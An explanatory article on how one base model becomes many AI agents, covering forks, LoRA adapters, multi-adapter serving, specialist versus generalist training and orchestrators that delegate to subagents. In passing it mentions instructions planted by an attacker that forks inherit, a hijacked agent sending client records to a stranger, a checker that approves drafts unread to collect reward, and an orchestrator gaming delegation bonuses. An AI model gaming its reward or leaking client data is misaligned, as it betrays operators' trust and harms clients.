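# Specialised and Copied AI Agents: Training, Risks, Testing and Accountability

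## How one base model becomes many agents

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in steps, using a large language model (a neural network trained on text) to decide each step. The program reads a request, takes an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and continues until the task is complete. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers on such agents, distinguishes systems in which one agent does all the work from systems in which several agents with distinct roles divide it. Those several agents often run on the same model. An operator can start a second agent, or a thousandth, for little more than the price of the computing time, and can then specialise some of them for particular jobs.

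### Model, agent and instance

A model is a trained network, stored as a large file of numbers called weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. The file does nothing on its own. An agent is a model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it act on a task. The base model is the model from which a family of agents descends. An instance is one running agent with its own history and its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far.

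Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, a proposal for labelling AI systems, draw nearly the same line. They use "system" for a model plus the software that runs it, and "instance" for a user plus a history of interaction, so two people who open ChatGPT at the same moment use one system and two instances. The distinction has a practical point. Instances of one system can behave quite differently, because their users instruct them differently, because an attacker has hijacked one of them, or through plain malfunction. Events in one conversation have no effect on another unless the two exchange messages or touch something in common, such as the same bank account. (This holds only approximately: as Chan and colleagues concede, two instances on one chip could interfere with each other through programming errors or computational shortcuts.)

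### What a copy carries over

Someone who copies only a model's weights, as anyone who downloads an openly published model does, gets the abilities and tendencies that training produced but not the instructions and tools that fit the model to a particular job. The new owner supplies those, and the resulting agent may act very differently from the one the original developer runs.

A copy, in the strict sense, is an instance that starts with the same weights, instructions and tools as another. Copies are identical at the start and diverge as they receive different inputs. A fork also starts with another instance's conversation or memory up to some point, and diverges from there.

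Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can start new agents fresh or fork them from an existing session. Its main agent can act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among other agents called subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an isolated instance of Claude with its own context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The subagent does its part of the task and returns only the result. According to *Claude Code Agents*, a third-party guide, an ordinary subagent starts from a short written summary of its task, while a fork sees the same instructions, tools, model and message history as the main session. The fork therefore needs no briefing, but it also inherits any problems in the conversation, such as a mistaken assumption or an instruction inserted by an attacker.

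For that reason, Chan and colleagues suggest that a forked instance's label might record its ancestors. They count every branch as a separate instance, including one created by regenerating a chatbot's answer. They also allow for merges, in which software combines two users' histories into a new instance while the originals keep running, so an instance can have two parents.

### Ways of narrowing a copy

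A variant is an agent that differs from its base in instructions, tools, memory or weights. The easiest way to make one is to write it a role. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* defines a subagent with a short text file containing a name, a description of when to use the subagent, and a system prompt, which the model reads before anything else. If the user edits the file, the revised subagent is usually ready for the next task within seconds. An agent specialised only by its instructions is a prompted role. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (Wu and Markchom, 2026) contrasts building a team from prompted roles with giving each agent a different model. Its own system answers questions about cartoons. In the main version, the same small OpenAI model describes the picture, answers the question and checks the answer, with a different prompt for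 each step.

Restricting an agent's tools limits it more firmly, because the surrounding software enforces the restriction whatever text the model produces. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for changing them. However, a single permissive tool can undermine the restriction. One of the sample code reviewers in the company's documentation has access to a command line, which can also be used to change files.

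An operator can also give an agent a private memory. In Claude Code, this is a file of notes that a subagent keeps between sessions. According to the third-party guide claude.nagdy.me, the software adds the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever limit comes first, to the system prompt at the start of each session. The notes therefore act as further instructions, written by the agent for itself. Two copies with separate notes are no longer strictly copies once those notes differ.

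Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights or adds new ones, by training an already trained model further. A specialist is an agent fine-tuned for one role, and a generalist is an agent meant for many kinds of task. The lightest form of fine-tuning trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the base stays fixed. Full fine-tuning may alter every weight, and it produces a new model as large as the old one. Reinforcement learning on the role lets the agent attempt the job, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It can shape a whole course of action, while other fine-tuning trains the agent to imitate worked examples. Because it is a different kind of training signal, a developer can apply it to an adapter or to the full set of weights.

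### The arithmetic of an adapter

The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices, rectangular tables of weights that multiply whatever passes through them. Take one such matrix W. Full fine-tuning would change each of its entries. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

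W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer sets r, called the rank, far below d and k. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the variant is identical to its base until training changes B.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, the sums are:

- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
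- adapter: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

The adapter is 1/128 of the matrix, or about 0.78%. An adapter's size is its rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a rank-r adapter on a square matrix of width n, the share is 2r/n, so it falls as models grow wider. The adapter's share of the whole model is smaller still if the developer adapts only some of the matrices. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) puts rank-16 adapters for a model of 70 billion weights at 0.28% of the model's size, roughly 400 megabytes against 140 gigabytes.

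The saving also restricts the correction, which can change the output in at most 16 independent directions, because A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16 and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a low-rank change, and their results on the models of the time supported this. On RoBERTa-large, a language model of 355 million weights, training 0.8 million added weights gave an average score of 89.0 over eight language-understanding tests, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. In most of those tests, the model labels a sentence or a pair of sentences, which is very different from running a project for an afternoon.

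The file's size, under 1% of the base model's, does not measure how much the behaviour has changed. Although A and B are small, their product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, and adding it can change every entry of W.

### Why one server can hold many variants

An operator can add BA into W once and run the result at the speed of the original model, which works well for a single variant. Doing this for a hundred variants would mean storing a hundred full-size models. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Hu and colleagues calculated that this would take about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for one base model and a hundred adapters.

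Keeping the two parts separate also lets variants share computation. For an input x, the output of the adapted matrix is Wx + BAx. Wx takes most of the computation and involves only the base model, so a server can compute it for many variants' requests together, then add each variant's own BAx. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) built such a server in *S-LoRA*. It kept all the adapters in ordinary memory and moved only those in use onto the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model, which let it serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU. *LoRA Land* (2024) later demonstrated the approach publicly, using one GPU to serve 25 fine-tuned versions of a model with 7 billion weights to thousands of users.

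Because agents can easily share the model's weights, memory for context becomes the scarce resource. As a model reads, the server stores intermediate results for every piece of text in the KV cache, so that the model need not process the whole text again for each new word. When two requests to the same model open with the same text, the server can store the results for that opening once. Agents with different adapters can't share results this way, because each adapter changes the intermediate results even when the text is identical. Wang and colleagues describe 16 agents with 16 different adapters, all reading the same text of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) on a model with 8 billion weights. Each agent needs 4 gigabytes of cache, for a total of 64. Giving agents their roles through prompts avoids the problem only in part. These agents can share the cache for a long document only if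 it comes before the words that set their roles apart, but a system prompt normally comes first.

Engineers have found ways to avoid much of this. Wang and colleagues split the cache into a large part from the frozen base, which the server stores once, and a small part for each adapter, which reduces the 64 gigabytes to about 5. The method is approximate because the adapters' effects mix into the shared part after the network's first layer. It lowered accuracy on a test of tool use by 1.60%, compared with 21.0% for sharing the entire cache. *LRAgent* (2026) splits the cache in a similar way. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) uses adapters that take effect only from the point where the software switches them on, so the cache before that point can be reused.

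### A fleet of 600

A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs from one base model. As an example for later arguments, suppose an operator has one base model and four adapters, for software, contracts, bookkeeping and customer support. Each adapter comes with three role prompts, for drafting, checking drafts, and answering questions about finished work. That makes 12 configurations. The operator runs 50 instances of each, so 600 agents are at work at any moment.

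As a family tree, the fleet has the base model at its root. Four branches grow from it, one for each adapter, and the 150 agents on a branch have exactly the same weights. Each branch divides into three twigs, one for each role prompt, and every twig carries 50 leaves, which are the running instances. Two leaves on the same twig are copies. Picking any two of the 600 gives 179,700 possible pairs, which divide as follows:

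| Two agents with | Share at the start | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| the same adapter and the same role prompt | weights and set-up | 14,700 |
| the same adapter and different role prompts | weights | 30,000 |
| different adapters | the base model only | 135,000 |

Three in four pairs of agents therefore share no ancestor except the base model. The fleet still needs little storage. With a base model of 70 billion weights and the file sizes that Wang and colleagues report, the whole fleet's weights take up less than 142 gigabytes, compared with 560 gigabytes for four fully fine-tuned models.

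The tree records how the operator built the agents. Running agents can also start other agents, which creates a second line of descent. According to *Claude Code Agents*, subagents in Claude Code can nest five levels deep. If a contract drafter forks itself at noon, the fork belongs on the same twig as its parent and the other 49 drafters, but only the parent and the fork have that morning's conversation in their context, including any false instruction somebody planted in it.

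### One system, twelve or six hundred

People who build such fleets disagree about whether the four adapters are worth having. Wang and colleagues argue that a single model often cannot handle every stage of a workflow well, so each stage needs training on its own data. The argument for using role prompts instead is that an operator can rewrite one in a minute and can usually reuse it when a better base model arrives, while the adapters need retraining because their A and B fit one particular W. The choice depends on how much training improves performance beyond what a well-written prompt achieves. This has to be measured, and the answer can change with each new base model.

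The other disagreement is about how to count agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Their concern is legal liability, but the operator of the 600 agents faces the question sooner, when something first goes wrong. If the cause is in the base model, the fleet is one system and all 600 agents are suspect. If the cause is a careless role prompt, the suspects are the agents in one of the twelve configurations. If someone has hijacked a conversation, the problem may be limited to a single instance and any forks it has made. An operator who catches one bookkeeping agent sending client records to a stranger seldom knows at first which of these has happened, but has to decide whether to stop that agent, the 50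 with the same configuration, the 150 on the same adapter, or the whole fleet.

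## The case for training separate specialists

The operator of the 600 agents paid for four adapters, though it could have given every agent the same weights and relied on role prompts alone. One argument for the adapters is that an agent's work can be narrow. A bookkeeping agent reads an invoice, fills in the same few fields and passes them to the accounting software, thousands of times a day. It uses very little of what a general-purpose model can do, yet the operator pays to run the whole model on every invoice.

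### Small models for repetitive work

Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models can handle most subtasks in working agent systems, because these subtasks are "repetitive, scoped, and non-conversational". They call a language model small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user's agent, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion weights. Designers already put great effort into prompts that restrict a large model to a small part of its abilities, so they argue that a small model trained for that part should be enough. By their figures, serving a model of 7 billion weights involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can correct a fault overnight.

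They also argue that training settles behaviour that a prompt can only request. An agent's output usually goes to another program, which expects the amount in one field and the date in another. A generalist has learned dozens of formats and now and then produces the wrong one, whatever its prompt specifies. Fine-tuning on a single format makes such slips rarer. (It can't rule them out, since the model still picks each word by probability.)

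The evidence that small models are good enough is mixed. Belcak and colleagues cite a model of 8 billion weights from the software company Salesforce that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, leading models of the time, at calling tools. Some of their other comparisons are less useful to an operator choosing a model today, because they set a small model against much older large ones, in one case models of 70 billion weights from two years earlier. To the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, Belcak and colleagues reply that the studies behind it leave out fine-tuning for the task. They add that agent systems break problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. But that only moves the difficulty to the model that breaks up the problem, and they would still use a large model for that kind of work. *Small Language Models for Agentic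 Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends small models by default and large ones for long chains of reasoning, safety-critical judgement and the synthesis of long documents.

It is still unclear how much of an agent's work small specialised models could do. Belcak and colleagues estimated the share of model calls they could take over in three open-source agents: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through the screen. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, and did not test replacements.

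The saving also depends on the size of the base. An adapter on a model of 70 billion weights doesn't make the model cheaper to run, because every request still passes through the full base. The operator saves money only if training lets a much smaller model do the bookkeeping. Even then, as Belcak and colleagues concede, a specialist's server is harder to keep busy than a generalist's, and cost comparisons often leave out the staff and equipment needed to run it. They consider the question open. Serving many adapters from one base reduces idle time, but someone still has to train and maintain the adapters.

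### Turning a work log into training data

Belcak and colleagues describe how to replace a large model with small specialists. The operator collects 10,000 to 100,000 of the agents' calls to the large model, excluding conversations with people, and removes personal data. Software groups similar requests to find the recurring jobs. For each job, a developer picks a small model and fine-tunes it on the matching examples, sometimes using distillation, which trains it to imitate the large model's answers. The developer repeats the process as new records come in.

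At a time when openly published models were nearly useless as agents, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *AgentTuning* that the selection of records matters a great deal. They took six kinds of task, including household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping and database queries, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 attempt most of them, writing a short reason before each action. Each attempt produced a trajectory, the full record of instructions, reasons, actions and responses. They scored the trajectories automatically and kept only those with a perfect score, except in website navigation, which was so hard that they accepted two thirds. This left 1,866 trajectories from 35,341 instructions.

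They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models to imitate these records, mixing 20% agent data with 80% ordinary conversation. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, completed 84% of the household chores, up from 2% before the training. Without the filtering, its overall score on the six training tasks was 1.34 instead of 1.96, on a scale where 1 is the average of the models compared.

### One base, three trained roles

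Zeng and colleagues produced a single model for all six tasks. In *AutoAct*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided one task among three agents built on the same base model, each with its own LoRA adapter. A planner breaks the question down and chooses a tool. A tool agent fills in the details of the call, such as the search terms. A reflector checks the finished answer and has the other two try again if it looks wrong. The base model generated the training data by writing practice questions from a handful of examples and attempting them. The researchers kept only the 200 attempts that reached the right answer and trained each adapter on the parts for its role.

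They tested the arrangement on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources, and 360 school-science questions from ScienceQA. With a Llama 2 model of 70 billion weights, the scores out of 100 were:

| Version | HotpotQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Three roles, an adapter for each | 48.47 | 78.61 |
| One model trained on all three roles | 42.81 | 69.72 |
| Three prompted roles, no training | 32.84 | 61.94 |
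| Three adapters, trained on unfiltered attempts | 32.51 | 59.17 |

The middle rows separate the effect of training from the effect of splitting the model into specialists. On HotpotQA, training a single model added about 10 points over prompted roles, and splitting it into three added nearly 6 more. On ScienceQA, training added 7.8 points and the split added slightly more, 8.9 points, or 32 of 360 questions. The bottom row again shows that filtering matters, even more clearly than before, since adapters trained on unfiltered attempts did no better than plain prompts.

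When Qiao and colleagues split the tool role further, with one agent per tool, they concluded that the division was too fine. The fleet of 600 uses different adapters for different subjects, but only different prompts for drafting and checking. AutoAct is evidence for giving those two roles their own adapters as well, though the evidence comes from question answering with a 2023 model.

### Copies trained to differ

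A developer can also train copies separately without assigning them different subjects. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, made six copies of one model, three to generate answers and three to act as critics. Each generator answers a problem, then the critics read summaries of the others' answers and write revised answers. A majority vote picks the final answer, which stands in for an answer key during training. Each generator then trains on its own first answers that agreed with the vote. Each critic trains on its own exchanges that ended at the voted answer. A set share of those exchanges started out wrong, so the critic practises correcting mistakes. Because each copy learns only from its own successes, differences between the copies can persist and grow.

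Phi-3, a Microsoft model of about 4 billion weights, got 45.6% of competition mathematics problems right on its own, before any fine-tuning. Debate among copies of this base model raised the score to 53.4%, debate among copies of one fine-tuned model to 56.8%, and debate among separately trained copies to 58.8%. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the last gain is weak evidence on its own, although separately trained copies scored higher than copies of one fine-tuned model for all four models tested.

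The gap widened over five rounds of training. The separately trained copies rose from 58.8% to 66.0%, while the single fine-tuned model levelled off after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the decline to the single model settling on a narrow range of answers. To measure diversity, they calculated how probable one critic rated the other critics' responses. Under separate training this probability fell from round to round, as one would expect if the copies were diverging.

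The method requires training and running six models instead of one, and the experiments needed 120 to 240 gigabytes of GPU memory. The paper suggests sharing weights between the copies to reduce these requirements. Adapters would do that, if such small corrections let the copies diverge enough.

### Dividing credit for a shared result

In the methods so far, each agent imitates examples chosen for it. Reinforcement learning on a whole team instead scores the joint result, which makes it hard to tell how much each agent contributed. This is the credit assignment problem. Suppose a contract drafter and a checker each receive one point whenever a client accepts a contract. If the drafter is good, a checker that approves every draft unread will collect nearly as many points as a careful one.

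Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, studied it with two agents solving mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. To work out what the Thinker contributed, the software also has the Solver answer alone:

Thinker's credit = score with the Thinker − score of the Solver alone

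A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The Thinker's reward is the Solver's score with the Thinker's notes minus its score without them, so the Thinker earns 1 if the notes change a wrong answer to a right one, 0 if the score stays the same, and −1 if they change a right answer to a wrong one. This subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with its own.

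Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo answer's score leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as long as that answer doesn't depend on the Thinker's notes. Despite the concern about free-riding, a shared reward therefore already pushes the Thinker the right way on average. The subtraction can remove noise, namely the updates that reward the Thinker for answers the Solver would have reached anyway. Fewer attempts then go to waste, which matters when each one is long and expensive.

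The measured gains fit this reading. On a standard set of 500 problems, the new credit rule beat the shared reward for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On a much smaller set, where each problem is worth 2.5 points, it gained 10 to 15 points with three models and lost 12.5 with the fourth. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on the 500 problems under the new rule and 87.0% under the shared reward. The new rule also used extra computation for the solo runs, and the comparison did not give the shared reward the same budget.

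The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes two other ways to estimate each agent's contribution. One compares results across teams with different combinations of agents, and the other has a language model read the whole transcript and assess each agent's part in it. An orchestrator complicates this, because its decisions about whether to start an agent also deserve credit or blame. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists eight levels at which a method can assign credit, from the whole team down to a single token. It finds the least research on the orchestrator's decisions and on individual messages between agents.

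Even when credit is divided fairly between agents, the way training scores them can distort the results. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has an agent attempt each task several times and grades each attempt against the group's average. If a search agent's attempts typically score 0.3 and a writing agent's 0.7, their shared average would be near 0.5. Almost every search would then count as a failure and almost every piece of writing as a success, regardless of quality. *Dr. MAS* (2026) shows that a shared average can destabilise training, and instead grades each agent against its own past scores.

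### Whether joint training needs separate weights

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) defines two ways to train a team of agents together on a frozen base model. All roles can share one adapter, or each role can have its own, shared by every instance in that role. A single adapter learns from every role's experience, while separate adapters keep training for one role from interfering with another.

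Both effects appear in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), which trained a searcher and an answer-writer on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters then overtook it and their lead kept growing. An operator who stops training early could therefore reasonably conclude that separate adapters are not worthwhile, when longer training might have shown that they are.

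Agents with separate weights can also develop roles that nobody assigned. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) put seven agents into Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps the river clean. When each agent had its own adapter, three gathered 57 to 60 apples each, three gathered none and did the cleaning, and one barely moved. When all seven shared a single adapter, they behaved much alike. Separate adapters were not enough, since the division of labour disappeared when the agents had to write map coordinates freely instead of choosing from a menu of moves. In a cooking game, the same method produced one agent that did most of the work and another that waited about 72% of the time.

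### A deployment in software engineering

Few companies publish figures for trained specialists in commercial use. Cosine sells programming agents to banks, defence firms and other regulated businesses. ZenML's *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Multi-Agent Orchestration in Code Generation* (2025) summarises a talk about Cosine's system that the company gave with Amazon's cloud division. Many of Cosine's customers can't send their code to an outside model and have few GPUs of their own, so the company trains its own orchestrator and the workers that write the code. For the most constrained installations, it runs both roles on a single base model and swaps adapters between turns.

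Following the methods above, a large model coordinates agents on software problems, automatic tests identify the successful attempts, and the smaller orchestrator learns to imitate them. The workers also start by imitating a stronger model before moving on to reinforcement learning, because a weak model that skips imitation takes a long time to earn any useful reward. Distillation replaced a great deal of manual labour. For an earlier product, five people had spent three months writing and labelling examples.

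All the results come from Cosine itself, which reports 60% less GPU capacity from swapping adapters, a third of the delay of generic multi-agent software, and about 20% fewer errors in the finished code. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the orchestrator and workers together scored 31% higher than a worker alone on the same number of GPUs. This shows the value of adding an orchestrator, but not that a trained orchestrator beats a prompted one, which the case for specialists depends on. The speakers themselves advised companies to try better prompts and document search before any fine-tuning.

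### The loss of general skill

The main objection to all this is that narrow training damages whatever it doesn't practise. Zeng and colleagues measured the damage by leaving out the ordinary conversation and training on agent records alone. They then tested the models on six agent tasks that were not in the training data and on general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation, again on scales where 1 is the average of the models compared:

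| Training of Llama 2 | 7 billion weights: new agent tasks | 7 billion: general tests | 70 billion: new agent tasks | 70 billion: general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Agent records only | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Agent records and conversation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

The small model lost about two thirds of its general score and became worse at unfamiliar agent tasks than it had been before any agent training. The large model lost far less of its general score and still improved on unfamiliar tasks. This weakens the argument for small models, because narrow training did the most harm to the models that save the most money. The models date from 2023, and newer small models may be harmed less.

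Mixing in general data prevented nearly all of the loss, which is a strong reply for a developer who has such data and is willing to pay for the longer training. Supporters of specialists can also point out that the operator can restore the generalist immediately by switching off an adapter. Losing an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, does not make an agent worse at bookkeeping.

However, work doesn't arrive sorted by specialty. A customer might ask the support agent whether a contract clause entitles her to a refund, even though the support adapter wasn't trained on contracts. If the system detects that the question is outside the agent's role, it can pass it to the contracts adapter or a large model. Otherwise, the support agent answers without the relevant training, in the same confident format as its other answers. Narrow training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful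 requests, which is a separate problem from lost skill.

### Specialists as teachers

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, compared specialists with a generalist directly and then combined the two. Their agents operate ordinary computer programs by looking at screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. Starting from UI-TARS, an open model of 7 billion weights, they trained one specialist for each of five programs by reinforcement learning, and one generalist on all five together. They then collected 3,500 successful trajectories from the specialists, trained a new generalist to imitate them, and gave it further reinforcement learning on all five programs. The success rates on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, were (in %):

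| Agent | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Five specialists | 37.7 | 38.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Generalist, trained directly | 36.2 | 39.7 | 19.9 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |
| Generalist, imitation only | 30.4 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Generalist, imitation then further training | 40.5 | 42.3 | 22.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 34.5 |

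Sun and colleagues conclude that a generalist learns poorly when trained on several programs at once, and that training specialists first avoids this problem. On all five programs, the final generalist outperformed the specialist trained for that program. A generalist trained only to imitate the specialists, however, did worse than the one trained directly.

The differences between the top scores in the table are small, however. OSWorld has 136 tasks for these five programs, and each agent attempted them three times. Calculating from the percentages, the specialists succeeded in about 124 of 408 attempts, the directly trained generalist in about 118, and the final generalist in about 133. The specialists' lead of six successes over the directly trained generalist is weak evidence for preferring specialists, and the final generalist's lead of nine over the specialists is not much stronger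 evidence for preferring a generalist. Both the specialists and the directly trained generalist improved from 11.3% to roughly 30%, which is far too large a gain to be chance.

The quality of the scoring mattered more than the choice between them. During training, another model judged which actions had helped. On VS Code, a specialist trained with a purpose-built judge reached 37.7%. Training with an off-the-shelf judge lowered the agent's score from 13.0% to 10.1% or 11.6%, depending on the training method. An operator without a reliable way to score the work can therefore pay to train a specialist that performs worse than the original agent.

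The final generalist also had more training than either rival, because it drew on the trial and error of five specialists before starting its own. Some of its lead may come from that extra practice rather than the order of the training stages. All the tasks were short, taking a human expert fewer than 20 steps, and people succeed at about 74.5% of them. An operator who accepts the result anyway would use the five specialist adapters only as a stage in training and deploy the generalist.

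## The case for running copies of one generalist

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in early 2026, also learned partly from worked examples written by in-house specialist models, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Users still run a single generalist. For a large task, it starts more instances of itself and writes a role for each, such as physics researcher or fact checker.

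People who prefer this arrangement point out that a strong generalist can be given a new role with little effort. The operator of the 600 agents has four adapters, and none of them fits if a client needs help with a customs dispute. A generalist can start on it as soon as a person or another agent writes a paragraph of instructions. Kimi's launch announcement advertises the absence of predefined roles and hand-built workflows.

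A better base model also improves every agent at once. Training for one ability can even improve others. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, K2.5's score rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These gains are small, but they contrast with the losses Zeng and colleagues measured when they trained small models on agent records alone.

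An operator running copies of one generalist has one set of weights to test, serve and repair, and any server can take any job. A large model can also need less compute per token than its size suggests. K2.5, for example, is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. It uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights at a time, about 3%, although the server has to keep all of them available.

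Upgrading is not always automatic, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, wanted to use OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol in a test in July 2026. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the model was unusually sensitive to literal and emphasised wording, and its agents fell into runaway spirals. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts and went back to GPT-5.5. Rewriting prompts is still much less work than retraining adapters, but someone has to do it and test the result.

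### How an orchestrator divides a task

Suppose a client sends 40 supply contracts and asks which of them let the supplier raise prices. K2.5's orchestrator has two special tools for such a job, one that creates a subagent and one that gives it a task. The work could go as follows:

1. The orchestrator reads the request and decides whether to divide it.
2. It creates a subagent configuration, with a name and a system prompt, for instance "find any clause that allows a price increase and quote it".
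3. It assigns one contract to each of 40 instances of that configuration, many of them at the same time.
4. Each instance starts with an empty history. It reads its contract, uses whatever tools it needs, and returns a single message.
5. The orchestrator compares the 40 messages, sends out further tasks if something is missing or contradictory, and writes the answer.

All 40 readers are copies of one another. If the operator uses one model throughout, they also share the orchestrator's weights but have a different prompt from it.

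The orchestrator may do very little of the work. On BrowseComp, a test that requires long web research, Moonshot allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent 100.

### Why separate contexts help identical models

If each contract has 25,000 tokens, the 40 contracts total a million, about four times the 256,000 that K2.5 could take in during Moonshot's tests. Each subagent needs room for only one contract. If each subagent reports back in 300 tokens, the orchestrator reads 12,000 tokens instead of a million.

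Separation can help even when everything would fit in one context. A single agent that reaches the last contract has 39 similar documents in its context, along with its own earlier conclusions about them. Lin describes a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A lone agent has to keep the goal, its current position and the details of the current leaf in one context. It tends to either lose track of the goal or do worse on the details. Lin suspects that swarms scale mainly because they divide the context, and less because they work in parallel. Cursor didn't test the two explanations separately.

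Moonshot's results on BrowseComp offer some support:

| K2.5 on BrowseComp | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent, full history | 60.6 |
| One agent that discards its history when it grows too long | 74.9 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 78.4 |

In the first version, any question that overflowed the context counted as a failure. The full system scored 17.8 points higher, but a single agent that discarded old material gained 14.3 of those points. Most of the improvement therefore came from managing the context, which doesn't require a second agent. Subagents added the other 3.5 points, perhaps because they keep useful findings that a single agent discards. That 3.5-point difference comes from one run of each version.

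The short reports also lose information. A subagent that reads only contract 7 can't notice that the contract's price clause depends on a schedule attached to contract 23. It may leave the reference to that schedule out of its report, and the orchestrator then has no reason to look. A fork would start with everything its parent had read, but it would lose most of the benefit of a clean context.

Fresh contexts can also help with checking work. Lin reports that Cursor showed some reviewers the worker's whole transcript, others only its output, and others only the finished code. Reviewers given any one of these views missed some errors, but combining several views caught more. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models, so its results don't show how well copies can check one another. Copies may share the same blind spots even when they start with fresh contexts.

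### Training an orchestrator to delegate

An orchestrator that is free to delegate may still do everything itself. Moonshot addresses this with parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), which trains only the orchestrator, while the subagents run on fixed snapshots from earlier in the model's training. The training software treats the subagents' reports like search results, as information for the orchestrator to use. Training only the orchestrator avoids much of the credit assignment problem. To save computation, Moonshot begins with small subagents and later switches to larger ones.

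The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (rate at which subagents finish their tasks) + (quality of the final result)

The first bonus counters what *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator defaults to working alone. But it also encourages the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second bonus counters this by rewarding completed subtasks. An orchestrator could presumably still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. By the end, only the quality of the result earns a reward.

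Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the orchestrator's steps + the slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 38 steps. The stage counts as 1 + 38 = 39 critical steps, although the agents took 61 steps in total. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two halves of 19 steps, the count falls to 20. If it instead starts a fourth subagent that repeats the 10-step job, the count stays at 39. Needless copies therefore neither improve nor worsen the count, although the operator pays for their computation.

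The practice tasks also encourage delegation because they include searches across many independent sources and downloads of many files, which a single agent can hardly complete within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. According to Kimi, the finished system can direct up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task.

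### Training agents to work with each other

In Moonshot's design, subagents report to an orchestrator. OpenAI also trains agents to communicate directly with each other. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously built AI systems for poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, said in 2026 interviews that the company sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together, Understanding AI reports.

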